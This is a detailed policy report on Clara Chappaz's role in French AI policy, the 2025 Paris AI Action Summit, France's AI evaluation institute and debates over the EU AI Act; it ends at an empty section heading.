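# Clara Chappaz, the Paris AI Action Summit and France's AI evaluation institute

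## Who is Clara Chappaz, and what was her job in French AI policy?

Clara Chappaz is a French business executive and official who was responsible for artificial intelligence and digital affairs in the French government from September 2024 to October 2025. During that time, France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France also set up INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, which Chappaz announced on 31 January 2025. The Paris summit gave more attention to investment and everyday uses of AI than the two earlier summits in the series, which had dealt mainly with the dangers of advanced AI. Critics have charged that France put innovation ahead of safety. How far this criticism applies to Chappaz depends partly on which decisions her office allowed her to make.

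### From online retail to the Élysée

According to the OECD's *Clara Chappaz*, a speaker biography, she graduated from the ESSEC business school, worked for e-commerce start-ups in Asia and took a Harvard MBA in 2018. ActuIA's *Clara Chappaz*, a profile on a French AI news site, names the start-ups as Zalora and Lyst and adds that she then founded Lullaby, a marketplace for baby products. Her declaration of interests to the HATVP, the authority that checks French office-holders for conflicts of interest, gives the dates of her next two jobs. She was commercial director of Vestiaire Collective, a Paris platform for second-hand luxury goods, from February 2019 to September 2021. She had held no post in AI research before or during her next job, running the Mission French Tech, the economy ministry's team for supporting start-ups, from November 2021 to September 2024.

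On 21 September 2024, President Emmanuel Macron appointed Chappaz secretary of state, the lowest rank in a French government, on the proposal of Prime Minister Michel Barnier. The decree, published in the state gazette, the Journal officiel (2024), placed her under the minister for higher education and research and let her attend cabinet only for matters within her remit. Her title added AI to that of her predecessor, Marina Ferrari, who was responsible only for "digital affairs" under a February 2024 decree, also in the Journal officiel (2024).

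Within weeks, the deputy Philippe Latombe objected to this arrangement in a written question of 8 October 2024, *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*. He pointed out that digital affairs now ranked last in the government's order of protocol. He thought that moving the post to the research ministry drastically cut its reach, and that a title that put AI first suggested neglect of everything else, including cybersecurity. He also asked what resources Chappaz would have to handle all her responsibilities at once.

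The government changed before he had an answer. On 23 December 2024, under the new prime minister, François Bayrou, Chappaz became minister delegate, a minister who handles a set portfolio under a senior minister, in her case the minister for the economy. She held that post until 5 October 2025, as HATVP's *Délibération n° 2025-388 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025) records. Naïma Moutchou then received the portfolio, together with the civil service, in the French government's list of early October, but that government collapsed almost at once. On 12 October a further decree in the Journal officiel (2025) made Anne Le Hénanff minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, and she now holds the post.

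A decree of 10 December 2025 named Chappaz ambassador for digital affairs and AI, at the foreign ministry. According to Paris Blockchain Week's speaker biography, *Clara Chappaz*, she made domestic policy through regulation, funding and legislation as minister, and spoke for France in bodies such as the G7, the UN and the OECD as ambassador. She had also asked the HATVP to approve a one-person consultancy, to be named ysia. It agreed, with conditions. Until 5 October 2028, she may not work for or lobby the departments she had at her disposal as minister delegate. The HATVP also invited her to consult it before taking clients in AI or digital technology. It ruled only on whether the consultancy was compatible with her past ministerial posts, and left her superiors to decide whether it was compatible with the ambassadorship.

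Perreau (2026), in *Clara Chappaz*, reported for the newspaper *Les Echos* on 24 July 2026 that Chappaz was becoming an adviser to President Macron. On 24 August the cabinet appointed the diplomat Adrien Abecassis to succeed her as ambassador, according to Satellifacts' *Adrien Abecassis* (2026). Her new brief covers attractiveness (drawing investment and talent to France), digital affairs and AI. FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026) describes the work as the promotion of French technology companies, digital sovereignty and the protection of minors on online platforms. The job brings her closer to the president than she was in 2025, but it makes her part in decisions harder to trace because advisers do not sign decrees or answer questions in parliament.

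### Who decided what

Five people or offices shared responsibility for French AI policy while Chappaz was in government, and the president was in charge of the summit. In March 2024, six months before Chappaz took office, Macron asked Anne Bouverot to organise it, according to an AI handbook from the French United Nations association (AFNU, 2025). Bouverot is an engineer with a doctorate in computer science who had led the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, and chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. As special envoy, an unpaid role, she reported to Macron rather than to a minister. Five working groups on the summit's themes had been meeting since the summer of 2024.

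Chappaz inherited a summit that already had a staff, a budget adviser and an organiser. Ministère de l'économie's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024 portant désignation du conseiller budgétaire et financier* (2024) assigned a financial adviser to the summit's general secretariat. The order calls the event a "Sommet sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle", and *sécurité* covers both safety and security in French. The name is weak evidence for when the French changed their minds about the theme, because the order may simply have kept an older working title. The foreign affairs committee of the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, heard Bouverot and Chappaz separately. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères*, the record of a round table on the summit, lists Bouverot as the president's special envoy for organising it. The Assemblée nationale's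 *Compte rendu n° 44, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) lists Chappaz as minister delegate for AI and digital affairs at a hearing on 18 March 2025. Bouverot kept her title after Chappaz had left the government, and the Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot* still lists her as special envoy for AI in 2026.

The prime minister coordinated the ministries and controlled much of the money. Bayrou wrote the preface to the French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a paper from the interministerial committee on AI. He began with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had startled the industry in late January, and warned that France and Europe could not let others leave them behind. The paper's chapters cover talent, sites for computing infrastructure, AI in public services, and helping the country adopt and master the technology.

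In November 2024 Chappaz opened a cybersecurity conference in Rennes and announced a €25 million call for projects on protecting data in cloud, quantum and AI systems. She presented the programme publicly but did not control its budget. According to the French government's *France 2030* (2024), the funds came from France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan that the general secretariat for investment steers on the prime minister's behalf, and the public bank Bpifrance ran the call.

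From December 2024, Chappaz reported directly to the economy minister, Éric Lombard. The signatures on Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national* (2025), a decree on appointments to an advisory committee, appear in order of rank, with Bayrou first, then Lombard, then Chappaz.

Within those limits her remit was wide, as the government set out on 11 March 2025 in its belated reply to Latombe. She was to support French and European digital companies and steer policy for developing and deploying ethical, sovereign and competitive AI. She also oversaw how France applied EU rules on online platforms and cybersecurity and national law on online harms, as well as programmes for people who struggle with digital services. The reply mentions the EU's AI Act as a framework her policy had to respect. It does not mention the evaluation of AI models,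 although she had announced INESIA some weeks before.

Chappaz could influence the tone of French AI policy, argue for it in Brussels and in parliament, and move policy work through the economy ministry, but she could not set the summit's agenda alone or decide the national AI budget.

### The summits and rules before Paris

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including France, the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them. They also backed an international scientific report on the risks, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio later led.

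South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. In Seoul, sixteen companies, including the French developer Mistral AI, promised to publish frameworks stating which risks from their models they would consider intolerable and what they would do as a model approached that point. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris, so anyone following the series could expect a review of the promises there.

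Both meetings also promoted AI safety institutes, a new kind of state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023, out of a task force with £100 million in initial funding. Institute staff get access to a model, sometimes before its release, and measure, for instance, how much it would help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Some tests look for signs of loss of control, the risk that a system acts against its operators' intentions and cannot be corrected or stopped. These institutes are usually not regulators, so they cannot forbid a release, and companies mostly cooperate by choice. In Seoul, ten countries, including France, and the EU agreed to link their institutes or equivalent bodies in a network, although France did not yet have such a body.

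Europe's binding rules on AI come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets duties for other uses according to their risk. The supplier of a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applications, must check that the system complies with the rules before putting it on the market. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. All developers of these models must provide documentation, though the requirements are lighter for open models, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious dangers and report incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. France therefore needed people who could test AI systems, whether or not it wanted an institute like Britain's.

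### The policy she inherited

France's national AI strategy dates from 2018, when the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani delivered a report to the government. The national audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), divides the strategy into phases. The first, from 2018 to 2022, strengthened research and covered only part of what Villani had identified. The second, which the government announced at the end of 2021 and mostly carried out from 2023, aimed to spread AI through the economy. Macron announced the third at the Paris summit.

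The document closest to Chappaz's own term is a report by an expert commission. According to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne created the commission in September 2023 under Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, and it gave Macron 25 proposals on 13 March 2024. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), the official English text, is mainly a plan for catching up. The members feared that France and Europe would fall behind the United States and China, estimated that AI could add €250–420 billion to French GDP over ten years, and proposed public spending of about €5 billion a year for five years.

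Their first part is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". They wrote that people should not fear AI but should be vigilant. They sorted the risks into imperfections such as false answers and bias, malicious uses such as cybercrime, and systemic risks to society as a whole. No existing system, they held, posed an existential risk, meaning the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Because that prospect was hypothetical and might never materialise, it could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach". Yet they concluded from it that France had to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems in order to see new risks coming, which sounds much like the case for a safety institute.

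The commission's reasoning on extreme risks is thin in places. The members discussed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but their footnote gives a different text, the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training large models. They judged that generative AI made physical, chemical or biological weapons no easier to produce than an online search did, but the only evidence they cited was a RAND Corporation study of biological attacks that used the models of the time. A chart lists "critical emergent behavior" among the dangers, but the chapter never explains it. The members' detachment is also open to question, since they included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a prominent sceptic of existential risk, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission states that they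 served in a personal capacity and worked independently of government, but developers still have an interest in how a state ranks these risks.

On evaluation, the members wanted auditors independent of the suppliers, common standards, and shared technical support for the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. They opposed giving all of that enforcement to one body, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", because each sector's regulator needed to learn about AI for itself. This objection to a single regulator left room for a separate institute that only tests. They recommended spending €15 million over five years on a French and European evaluation ecosystem, as part of a €27 billion plan that included €7.7 billion for semiconductors.

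Their international proposal was more ambitious. They urged France to use its summit to found a World AI Organization, with states holding half the seats and researchers, companies, local authorities and public-interest bodies the other half. It would set binding standards for AI systems and review the science, as the IPCC does for climate. They also wrote that talk of existential risk had prevailed at Bletchley, and that France had responded by recognising the risks but stressing the benefits. At the time, Chappaz was still running the Mission French Tech.

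## What did Chappaz do at the Paris summit, and did it sideline safety?

Chappaz promoted the AI Action Summit before it opened, helped present France to investors, and defended the results in parliament a month later. Bouverot had led the preparations, and Macron hosted the leaders and announced the largest investments. Experts still discussed safety at meetings around the summit, but the leaders gave it only one short paragraph of their final statement, and Macron left it out of his speech closing the first day.

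### Her part in the preparations

Shortly before the summit, Chappaz described its three aims to the start-up news site Maddyness, which called her the government's official representative for the event. The societal and cultural aim was to show the public what AI could do for them, since "one in two people in France has doubts about AI". The economic aim was to put French companies such as Mistral AI in front of researchers, heads of state and customers, partly through a business day for more than 3,000 people at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. The diplomatic aim was to win over other countries, particularly in the Global South, to a French and European idea of AI in which the technology is not controlled by a few companies.

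These aims did not include reducing the dangers of advanced models, although the planned discussions were to cover risks, cybersecurity and trustworthy AI. That week, *La Machine #17*, a newsletter on French AI by O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, quoted another interview in which she said Paris should embody a "third path" between a purely market-based vision and "overly coercive approaches".

She also travelled abroad before the summit. According to the Assemblée nationale record, she told the foreign affairs committee on 18 March 2025 that researchers, entrepreneurs and members of governments had said during these trips that they wanted to join France's approach. She did not name the countries or the people, so it is hard to tell how much support she won. In mid-January she announced that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI would attend. She launched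 INESIA at the end of that month, and just before the leaders met she announced that France had 35 sites ready for data centres, covering about 1,200 hectares.

Other people were responsible for most of what the public saw. Rachida Dati, the culture minister, organised the weekend of arts events. Bouverot described the summit as a mix of VivaTech (a Paris technology fair), Choose France (a meeting for foreign investors) and a diplomatic event. When Chappaz told the deputies what had been achieved, she said "we" and did not claim to have negotiated the final statement herself.

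### A wider agenda

France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to the summit, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Britain had limited the Bletchley meeting to about 100 people from 30 countries. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes for the programme: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. A steering committee of some 30 countries and institutions guided the preparations, and more than 800 people took part in contact groups.

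Bouverot had added subjects that the earlier summits had mostly left out, such as job losses and the environmental impact of AI. These are harms too, so the wider agenda was not necessarily less cautious. But the dangers of the most capable models now shared one of the five themes with cybersecurity and other questions of trust.

That theme continued three strands of work from Bletchley and Seoul, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which took part in it: the network of AI safety institutes, the scientific report on advanced AI, and the companies' safety commitments. The institutes' network also held its second meeting during the summit.

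The first International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio and written by nearly 100 experts, came out on 29 January 2025. It warned that general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or to loss of control. Bengio spent the week of the summit discussing these dangers at side events, some of which dealt mainly with loss of control, while the leaders mostly talked about other things.

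The companies' Seoul commitments fared worse. Many developers had kept their promise, according to CSIS, but none presented its safety framework at the summit, and they showed new products instead. The French hosts could have made time for a public review. The lack of presentations is better evidence that safety lost ground than the change in the summit's name, because the frameworks were due at this meeting.

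### The cyber-crisis exercise

The most practical security work was a crisis exercise that ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, ran on 11 February at Campus Cyber, a centre for the cybersecurity industry. It involved 200 professionals, 50 facilitators and observers, 20 nationalities and 70 companies, according to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025). The organisers spread experts in AI, cybersecurity and crisis management across several rooms. In each room, two facilitators revealed the scenario in stages and used a list of eleven questions to ask the players what they would do.

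In the first scenario, opportunistic attackers exploited a flaw in an open-source model and stole data through an AI office assistant. In the second, a hostile state corrupted the video-surveillance data behind a critical AI system at an airport. Players discussed how they would notice the attack, whom they would tell, and how to isolate a model they could no longer trust. Their recommendations included testing models for weaknesses before wide deployment, keeping records that let investigators trace a model's errors, and limiting automatic decisions in critical settings so people stay in control.

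ANSSI did not treat the scenarios as forecasts. In a press release the following day, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), it judged conventional cyberattacks more likely than AI-specific ones and called data poisoning like that in the airport scenario particularly complex to carry out. Its director, Vincent Strubel, wanted experts to assess risks objectively, away from both "merchants of fear" and "merchants of dreams". The agency also presented a paper on cyber risks to AI that 19 international partners had signed.

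This supports the French claim that the summit took security seriously, but the exercise covered protecting AI systems from human attackers. Apart from the advice on limiting automatic decisions, it had little bearing on loss of control.

### Investments and new bodies

In a television interview on the eve of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of mainly private investment in French AI. The United Arab Emirates had pledged €30–50 billion, including funding for a large data-centre campus, the Canadian fund Brookfield €20 billion, and the French telecoms group Iliad €3 billion. The total counts money that investors had promised to spend over several years.

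The next evening, in the speech *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) told investors that France had plentiful low-carbon electricity, much of it nuclear. He answered Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". He also promised simpler rules and faster permits, said Europe was usually too slow, and urged them: "Let's rush." He left "smart regulation" for the leaders' meeting the next day. He did not mention the dangers of advanced models, although he had said in an interview around the same time that AI could not be "the Wild West" and needed rules.

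Chappaz defended the investments before the deputies. She put the planned data centres at 3 to 4 gigawatts and said they were comparable to Stargate, the $500 billion American project, relative to the size of each country. Arnaud Le Gall, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, objected that a list of private investments with little public role was not a strategy, and that the Emirati fund was also a partner in Stargate. Chappaz answered that France needed the computing power and should not dwell on who paid for it. Her answer about capacity did not settle his question about who would control the data.

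The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion plan. More than 60 European companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it, and the Commission added €50 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres to train models.

Some initiatives at the summit had aims other than winning the race for computing power. Governments and companies backed Current AI, a foundation to fund open models, data and tools in the public interest. Chappaz said it began with €400 million. Before the summit, the government had hoped to raise €500 million in 2025 and €2.5 billion over five years. France also launched a coalition for sustainable AI with the United Nations and the European Union, to encourage smaller models and lower energy use. Some critics gave the hosts credit for this. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch,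 Müller and Spielkamp judged that the debate on making AI sustainable had become a permanent part of international politics.

### The final statement and its signatories

The leaders' text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, was not binding. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every national delegation had voted to approve it by the evening of 6 February, before the summit began.

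The English version published by the Prime Minister of Canada mentions safety in several places. It lists "safe" and "secure" among the qualities AI should have, along with "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". Safety also appears in a list of subjects for "global reflection", before sustainable development and innovation. In the fullest passage, a three-sentence paragraph, the signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. They then promise to keep addressing one specific risk, to "information integrity" (the reliability of what people read and see), and to continue work on transparency.

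The omissions are larger. Unlike the Bletchley declaration, the Paris statement doesn't warn of catastrophic harm. It also doesn't mention loss of control, biological or cyber weapons, the International AI Safety Report or the network of safety institutes. The signatories didn't ask whether companies had kept their promises, either. The statement's strongest commitments concern public-interest AI, energy and jobs.

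At the March hearing, the chair, Laetitia Saint-Paul, said about sixty countries had signed the summit declaration. Céline Calvez, a deputy from Macron's party, said more than a hundred had, and Chappaz did not correct her. Saint-Paul was right. The official list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) has 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Calvez had probably confused the signatories with the summit's participants, who came from over 100 countries.

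The Élysée's earlier release, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), made the signatories harder to count. It has 73 entries because it includes bodies such as UNESCO, Sciences Po and the company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. China, India, Japan and all 27 EU members are on both lists.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

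The two governments stayed out for different reasons. The Americans gave no precise explanation at the time, but according to CSIS, they reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'* also mentions reports of objections to words such as "open", "transparent" and "sustainable".

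Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's general position in his speech of 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the world standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and developing it in a way that benefits workers.

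His main argument was that hasty rules could kill a young industry. He attacked the EU's law on online platforms as a route to censorship, and its data protection law as a burden on small firms. He also warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying this would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (DW). He left before von der Leyen spoke. In March, Chappaz was asked about the speech and replied that companies wanting to grow in Europe had to follow European rules.

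Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite of Vance's. A government spokesperson said that ministers agreed with much of the text but found it short on practical detail about global governance and on "harder questions around national security". In a July 2025 letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated this explanation almost word for word and added that Britain had signed summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Still, the missing passages on weapons and misuse give the British explanation some support.

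Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French foreign policy institute Ifri, called the two refusals "a slap in the face for French diplomacy" in an interview for Coffey's *AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures*. She had expected the American decision but not the British one. On the day, the Élysée still hoped for more signatures, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Chappaz was still hopeful in March. She told the deputies that Britain had worked hard on the preparations, that Paris was only a first step, and that the summit was a diplomatic success even without the two countries.

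### The critics and the French reply

Safety campaigners had opposed the statement before the leaders adopted it. The Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, urged governments not to sign. In *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Davies (2025) reported for Euronews that the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, afterwards called the text a step backwards that did not address security threats. Tegmark also blamed its weakness for the refusals to sign. That may explain Britain's refusal, but the American objections were the opposite, and stronger language on safety would hardly have persuaded Vance.

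Amodei's description of the summit as a "missed opportunity" became the best-known criticism of it. His full statement, which Anthropic published, called for democracies to keep their lead over authoritarian states, more attention to security risks such as weapons and autonomous AI, and preparation for upheaval in the labour market. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and help outside evaluators measure the dangers, but the summit's statement contains neither. However, his call for democracies to keep their lead conflicted with France's decision to bring in as many countries as possible, including China, so not all of his disappointment was about safety.

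Other critics cared more about present-day harms. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told Davies that the text did not adequately deal with "real-world risks and harms", or with the inequalities that keep smaller countries from sharing in AI. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, said that words like "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant little without agreed definitions, and that on fundamental rights the signatories had merely "committed to talking more". She was more positive about the planned observatory on AI's energy use. These objections matter for the French defence because the hosts had justified the broader agenda partly by the need to deal with such harms.

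At the March hearing, Chappaz called the summit "an immense success" and said that, although its title did not call it a safety summit, it had put *sécurité* "at the heart" of the discussions. She was replying to a question about terrorists and organised crime, and went on to cite France's part in the network of safety institutes. If she meant the whole week, the network's meeting and ANSSI's exercise give her claim some support, but the leaders' statement does not, since it gives safety only a minor place. Still, CSIS goes too far in finding that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

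Two of her other claims are harder to defend. She said the aim had been to build "a true global governance of AI", but the signatories created no governing body. They reaffirmed earlier UN plans for a dialogue and a scientific panel, and left out the World AI Organization that Bouverot's commission had proposed in 2024. Chappaz also said the results included a joint declaration to regulate the use of algorithms in sensitive fields. If she meant the leaders' statement, she described it wrongly, because it sets no rules for any use of AI.

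## What does Chappaz say about AI risk and regulation?

Chappaz treats AI mainly as a question of power. The dangers she names most often are that France will depend on foreign technology and that hostile states or criminals will use AI against it. She defends the AI Act as long as it doesn't hold back European companies. Her fullest statements come from two Assemblée nationale hearings in March 2025: one before the foreign affairs committee on 18 March (*Compte rendu n° 44*) and one before the defence committee on 26 March (*Compte rendu n° 55*).

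### Power and dependence

Chappaz told the defence committee that AI was "a catalyst of power" and a means of economic domination. She said the United States and China were investing in it to extend their influence over the rest of the world, and that a country that bought all its AI from them would be vulnerable even if nobody attacked it.

For example, she told the deputies that Nvidia had a near-monopoly on AI chips and that the American authorities might later remove France from the list of countries that could buy them. She added that one Taiwanese company accounted for half of the world's semiconductor production and that European providers had only 13% of the cloud market. In June 2025 she extended the argument to culture in *Lancement concertation IA et culture* (Chappaz, 2025). She said Europe could lose the diversity of its languages and heritage if only models from other continents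 shaped how people came to knowledge and art.

Chappaz said Europe had to design AI, not just "consume or regulate" it. That required computing power, researchers and customers, as well as public trust, since people who fear a technology will not use it. She hoped that "AI cafés", informal public discussions held around the country, would reach two million people and make them feel entitled to try AI.

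This argument is stronger on vulnerability than on safety, because a French model can leak data or give dangerous advice as easily as an American one. Building in France also doesn't end the dependence she described, because French data centres need Nvidia's chips too.

Arnaud Le Gall, the La France insoumise deputy who had criticised the summit's investments, thought the government was ignoring its own warnings. Mistral AI, the government's favourite example of a French champion, was allied with Microsoft. He said French companies that stored data with an American cloud provider came under American law, so the Americans "don't need to attack us". He wanted ministers to warn companies about threats from allies as well as from Russia and China.

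Chappaz replied that Mistral needed distributors like Microsoft to grow, and that the partnership was good news in the circumstances. On the cloud, she pointed to SecNumCloud, a label that ANSSI gives to services secure enough for the most sensitive data and protected from foreign laws. She accepted that the government had not explained this well enough and promised to do more. A week later Aurélien Saintoul, from the same party, raised the education ministry's contract with Microsoft. She answered that it covered software licences and that sensitive data stayed on servers in France, but admitted that the state depended on Microsoft's software. She and her critics agreed that France was too dependent, but disagreed about whether deals with American companies would help it catch up or make the problem worse.

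### The dangers she names

Cyberattacks took up much of both hearings. Chappaz said that AI made them more complex, and that ANSSI had recorded 15% more incidents in 2024 than the year before. Her main answer was a bill that would put several EU rules into French law and raise the number of organisations with cybersecurity duties from about 500 to 15,000. She also wanted victims to talk about attacks. She said that a hospital in Bourg-en-Bresse had lost 52 servers but coped fairly well because its staff had earlier helped a neighbouring hospital through an attack and had prepared for their own.

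Chappaz cited the call for projects she had announced in Rennes as a response to data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the data a model learns from. The call had drawn about fifteen applications by March.

As an example of disinformation, Chappaz cited a faked video from 2022 in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. She noted that, according to ANSSI, hostile actors did not necessarily need AI for such campaigns. She relied on Viginum, the French service that detects foreign interference online, to counter them, along with the EU's law on online platforms and a plan to teach every lower-secondary pupil about manipulated information by 2027. When Valérie Bazin-Malgras of the right-wing group Droite républicaine asked about AI-generated images, Chappaz overstated the AI Act's reach by saying it prohibited their use to manipulate information. The Act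 bans some manipulative techniques that cause serious harm, but it only requires a label for most deepfakes, as she went on to explain.

She also worried about unequal access. She told the foreign affairs committee that thirteen million people in France already struggled with digital tools and that AI could widen the gap. At one hospital, she had found young doctors using AI to plan their shifts while some of their colleagues did not use it at all. Pupils in two school years were to have lessons on AI from September 2025.

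As ambassador in 2026, Chappaz kept most of these themes and gave more weight to children. In Fondation France-Asie's *Reflections on the New Delhi AI Impact Summit*, an interview about the summit that followed the one in Paris, she called protecting minors and fighting disinformation urgent. She asked who would write the rules for AI, and summed up her diplomacy as "less dependence means less vulnerability". She considered it a concrete result that thirteen leading developers had promised to publish data on how people use their systems and to test them in underrepresented languages.

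### Loss of control

Chappaz did not mention loss of control, or the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, at either hearing. She also did not mention them in her remarks to Maddyness before the Paris summit, her June 2025 speech, her preface to the government's AI plan for businesses or the 2026 interview. The closest she came was including "the opacity of algorithms" in a list of new vulnerabilities, without explaining it.

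Her silence does not show that she denies these risks. No deputy asked her about them directly, and an interview on partnerships in Asia is not an obvious place to raise them. She also told the foreign affairs committee that France absolutely had to strengthen its skills in AI safety.

Two members of the defence committee asked about human control of weapons. Frank Giletti, of the far-right Rassemblement national, asked whether increasingly autonomous weapons could weaken human control over France's nuclear deterrent. Chappaz had no responsibility for defence, so she properly said it was not for her to comment and that she would pass the question to the armed forces minister. Marie Récalde, a Socialist, asked whether a human would always remain in the loop when France developed lethal autonomous weapons. Chappaz described the AI Act's categories of use, which left the question open because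 the Act does not cover purely military systems.

### Regulating uses rather than technology

Chappaz's view of regulation follows from her belief that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that what matters is how people use it. She told the foreign affairs committee that this is why the AI Act concentrates on uses. This approach is attractive because the same model can draft an invoice or help a doctor read a scan, and it makes little sense to put the first use through the checks that the second needs.

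She called this the Act's "initial philosophy" and said it matched the position France had taken in the negotiations. But the original plan had changed after ChatGPT appeared and negotiators began to argue over rules for the models themselves. In November 2023, before Chappaz joined the government, France led opposition to any regulation of foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. Germany and Italy supported France, and the three governments wanted codes of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* collects press reports of the dispute.

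They did not get their way, and under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models have duties whatever their customers do with the models. Chappaz's description of the law is right about most of it but leaves out these duties. The omission matters most for the extreme risks she has not discussed. A company that puts a chatbot on its website cannot easily find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon, but the developer can test for this, as the Act requires for the most powerful models. A model that got out of control during development could also do harm before anyone had put it to a use that the law could classify.

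She did not attack the rules for models, and she found one of them helpful. It requires developers to summarise their training data, whatever the model is used for. When Céline Calvez asked how artists and AI companies could get on better, Chappaz pointed to a template that the European Commission was preparing for these summaries, which were meant to let authors enforce their rights.

Le Gall also objected that the EU had weakened its rules in 2023 and 2024 on the pretext of innovation, partly under pressure from the American technology giants and partly to satisfy Mistral. He asked why France had encouraged this. Chappaz said France had always argued for regulating how technology is used, and that the EU had adopted its ambitious law on online platforms during the French presidency. She did not address Mistral's influence, which Le Gall had some grounds to raise given the fight over foundation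 models.

### Simplifying or delaying the AI Act

Early in her time in government, Chappaz said that regulating the digital world was "not an end in itself" but a way to protect citizens without slowing innovation, according to the travel-industry site Tom Travel. On 18 March 2025 she called the AI Act a tool for competitiveness, welcomed the EU's wish to simplify, and promised that France would apply the Act in a balanced way that favoured innovation.

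Eight days later she defended the Act more combatively. She told the defence committee that Europeans could be proud of rejecting certain practices and had to be firm about it, even though some people said that Europe regulated while others innovated. In June she praised the Act as pioneering and demanding, and added that experience on the ground had to enrich it. She did not ask for a delay or rule one out in any of these statements.

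By then other governments were asking for a pause to the AI Act. *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that Czechia's deputy industry minister suggested a two-year delay for everything not yet in place at a meeting on 5 June. Spain's digital minister supported simpler rules there but not deregulation. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported that a month later a Commission spokesperson announced there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause.

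France publicly backed a delay to the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems six weeks after Chappaz left the government. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime* that Anne Le Hénanff supported a twelve-month freeze at a conference in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Le Hénanff argued that companies needed time to adapt and that a pause would avoid legal uncertainty, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. Chappaz did not make this decision, but it was consistent with her warnings about slowing innovation.

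The Commission proposed its changes the next day. The head of the European consumers' organisation BEUC told Euronews (2025) that they amounted to deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Supporters of a delay argued that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, a reason the Council of the EU included in the preamble of the amending law. The European Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Texte adopté du Parlement, 1ère lecture/lecture unique* (2026). They came into force on 27 July, the National Law Review reported, and moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028. The EU thus postponed the rules for particular uses, the part of the Act closest to Chappaz's own principle, while the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August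 2025.

### "Osez l'IA"

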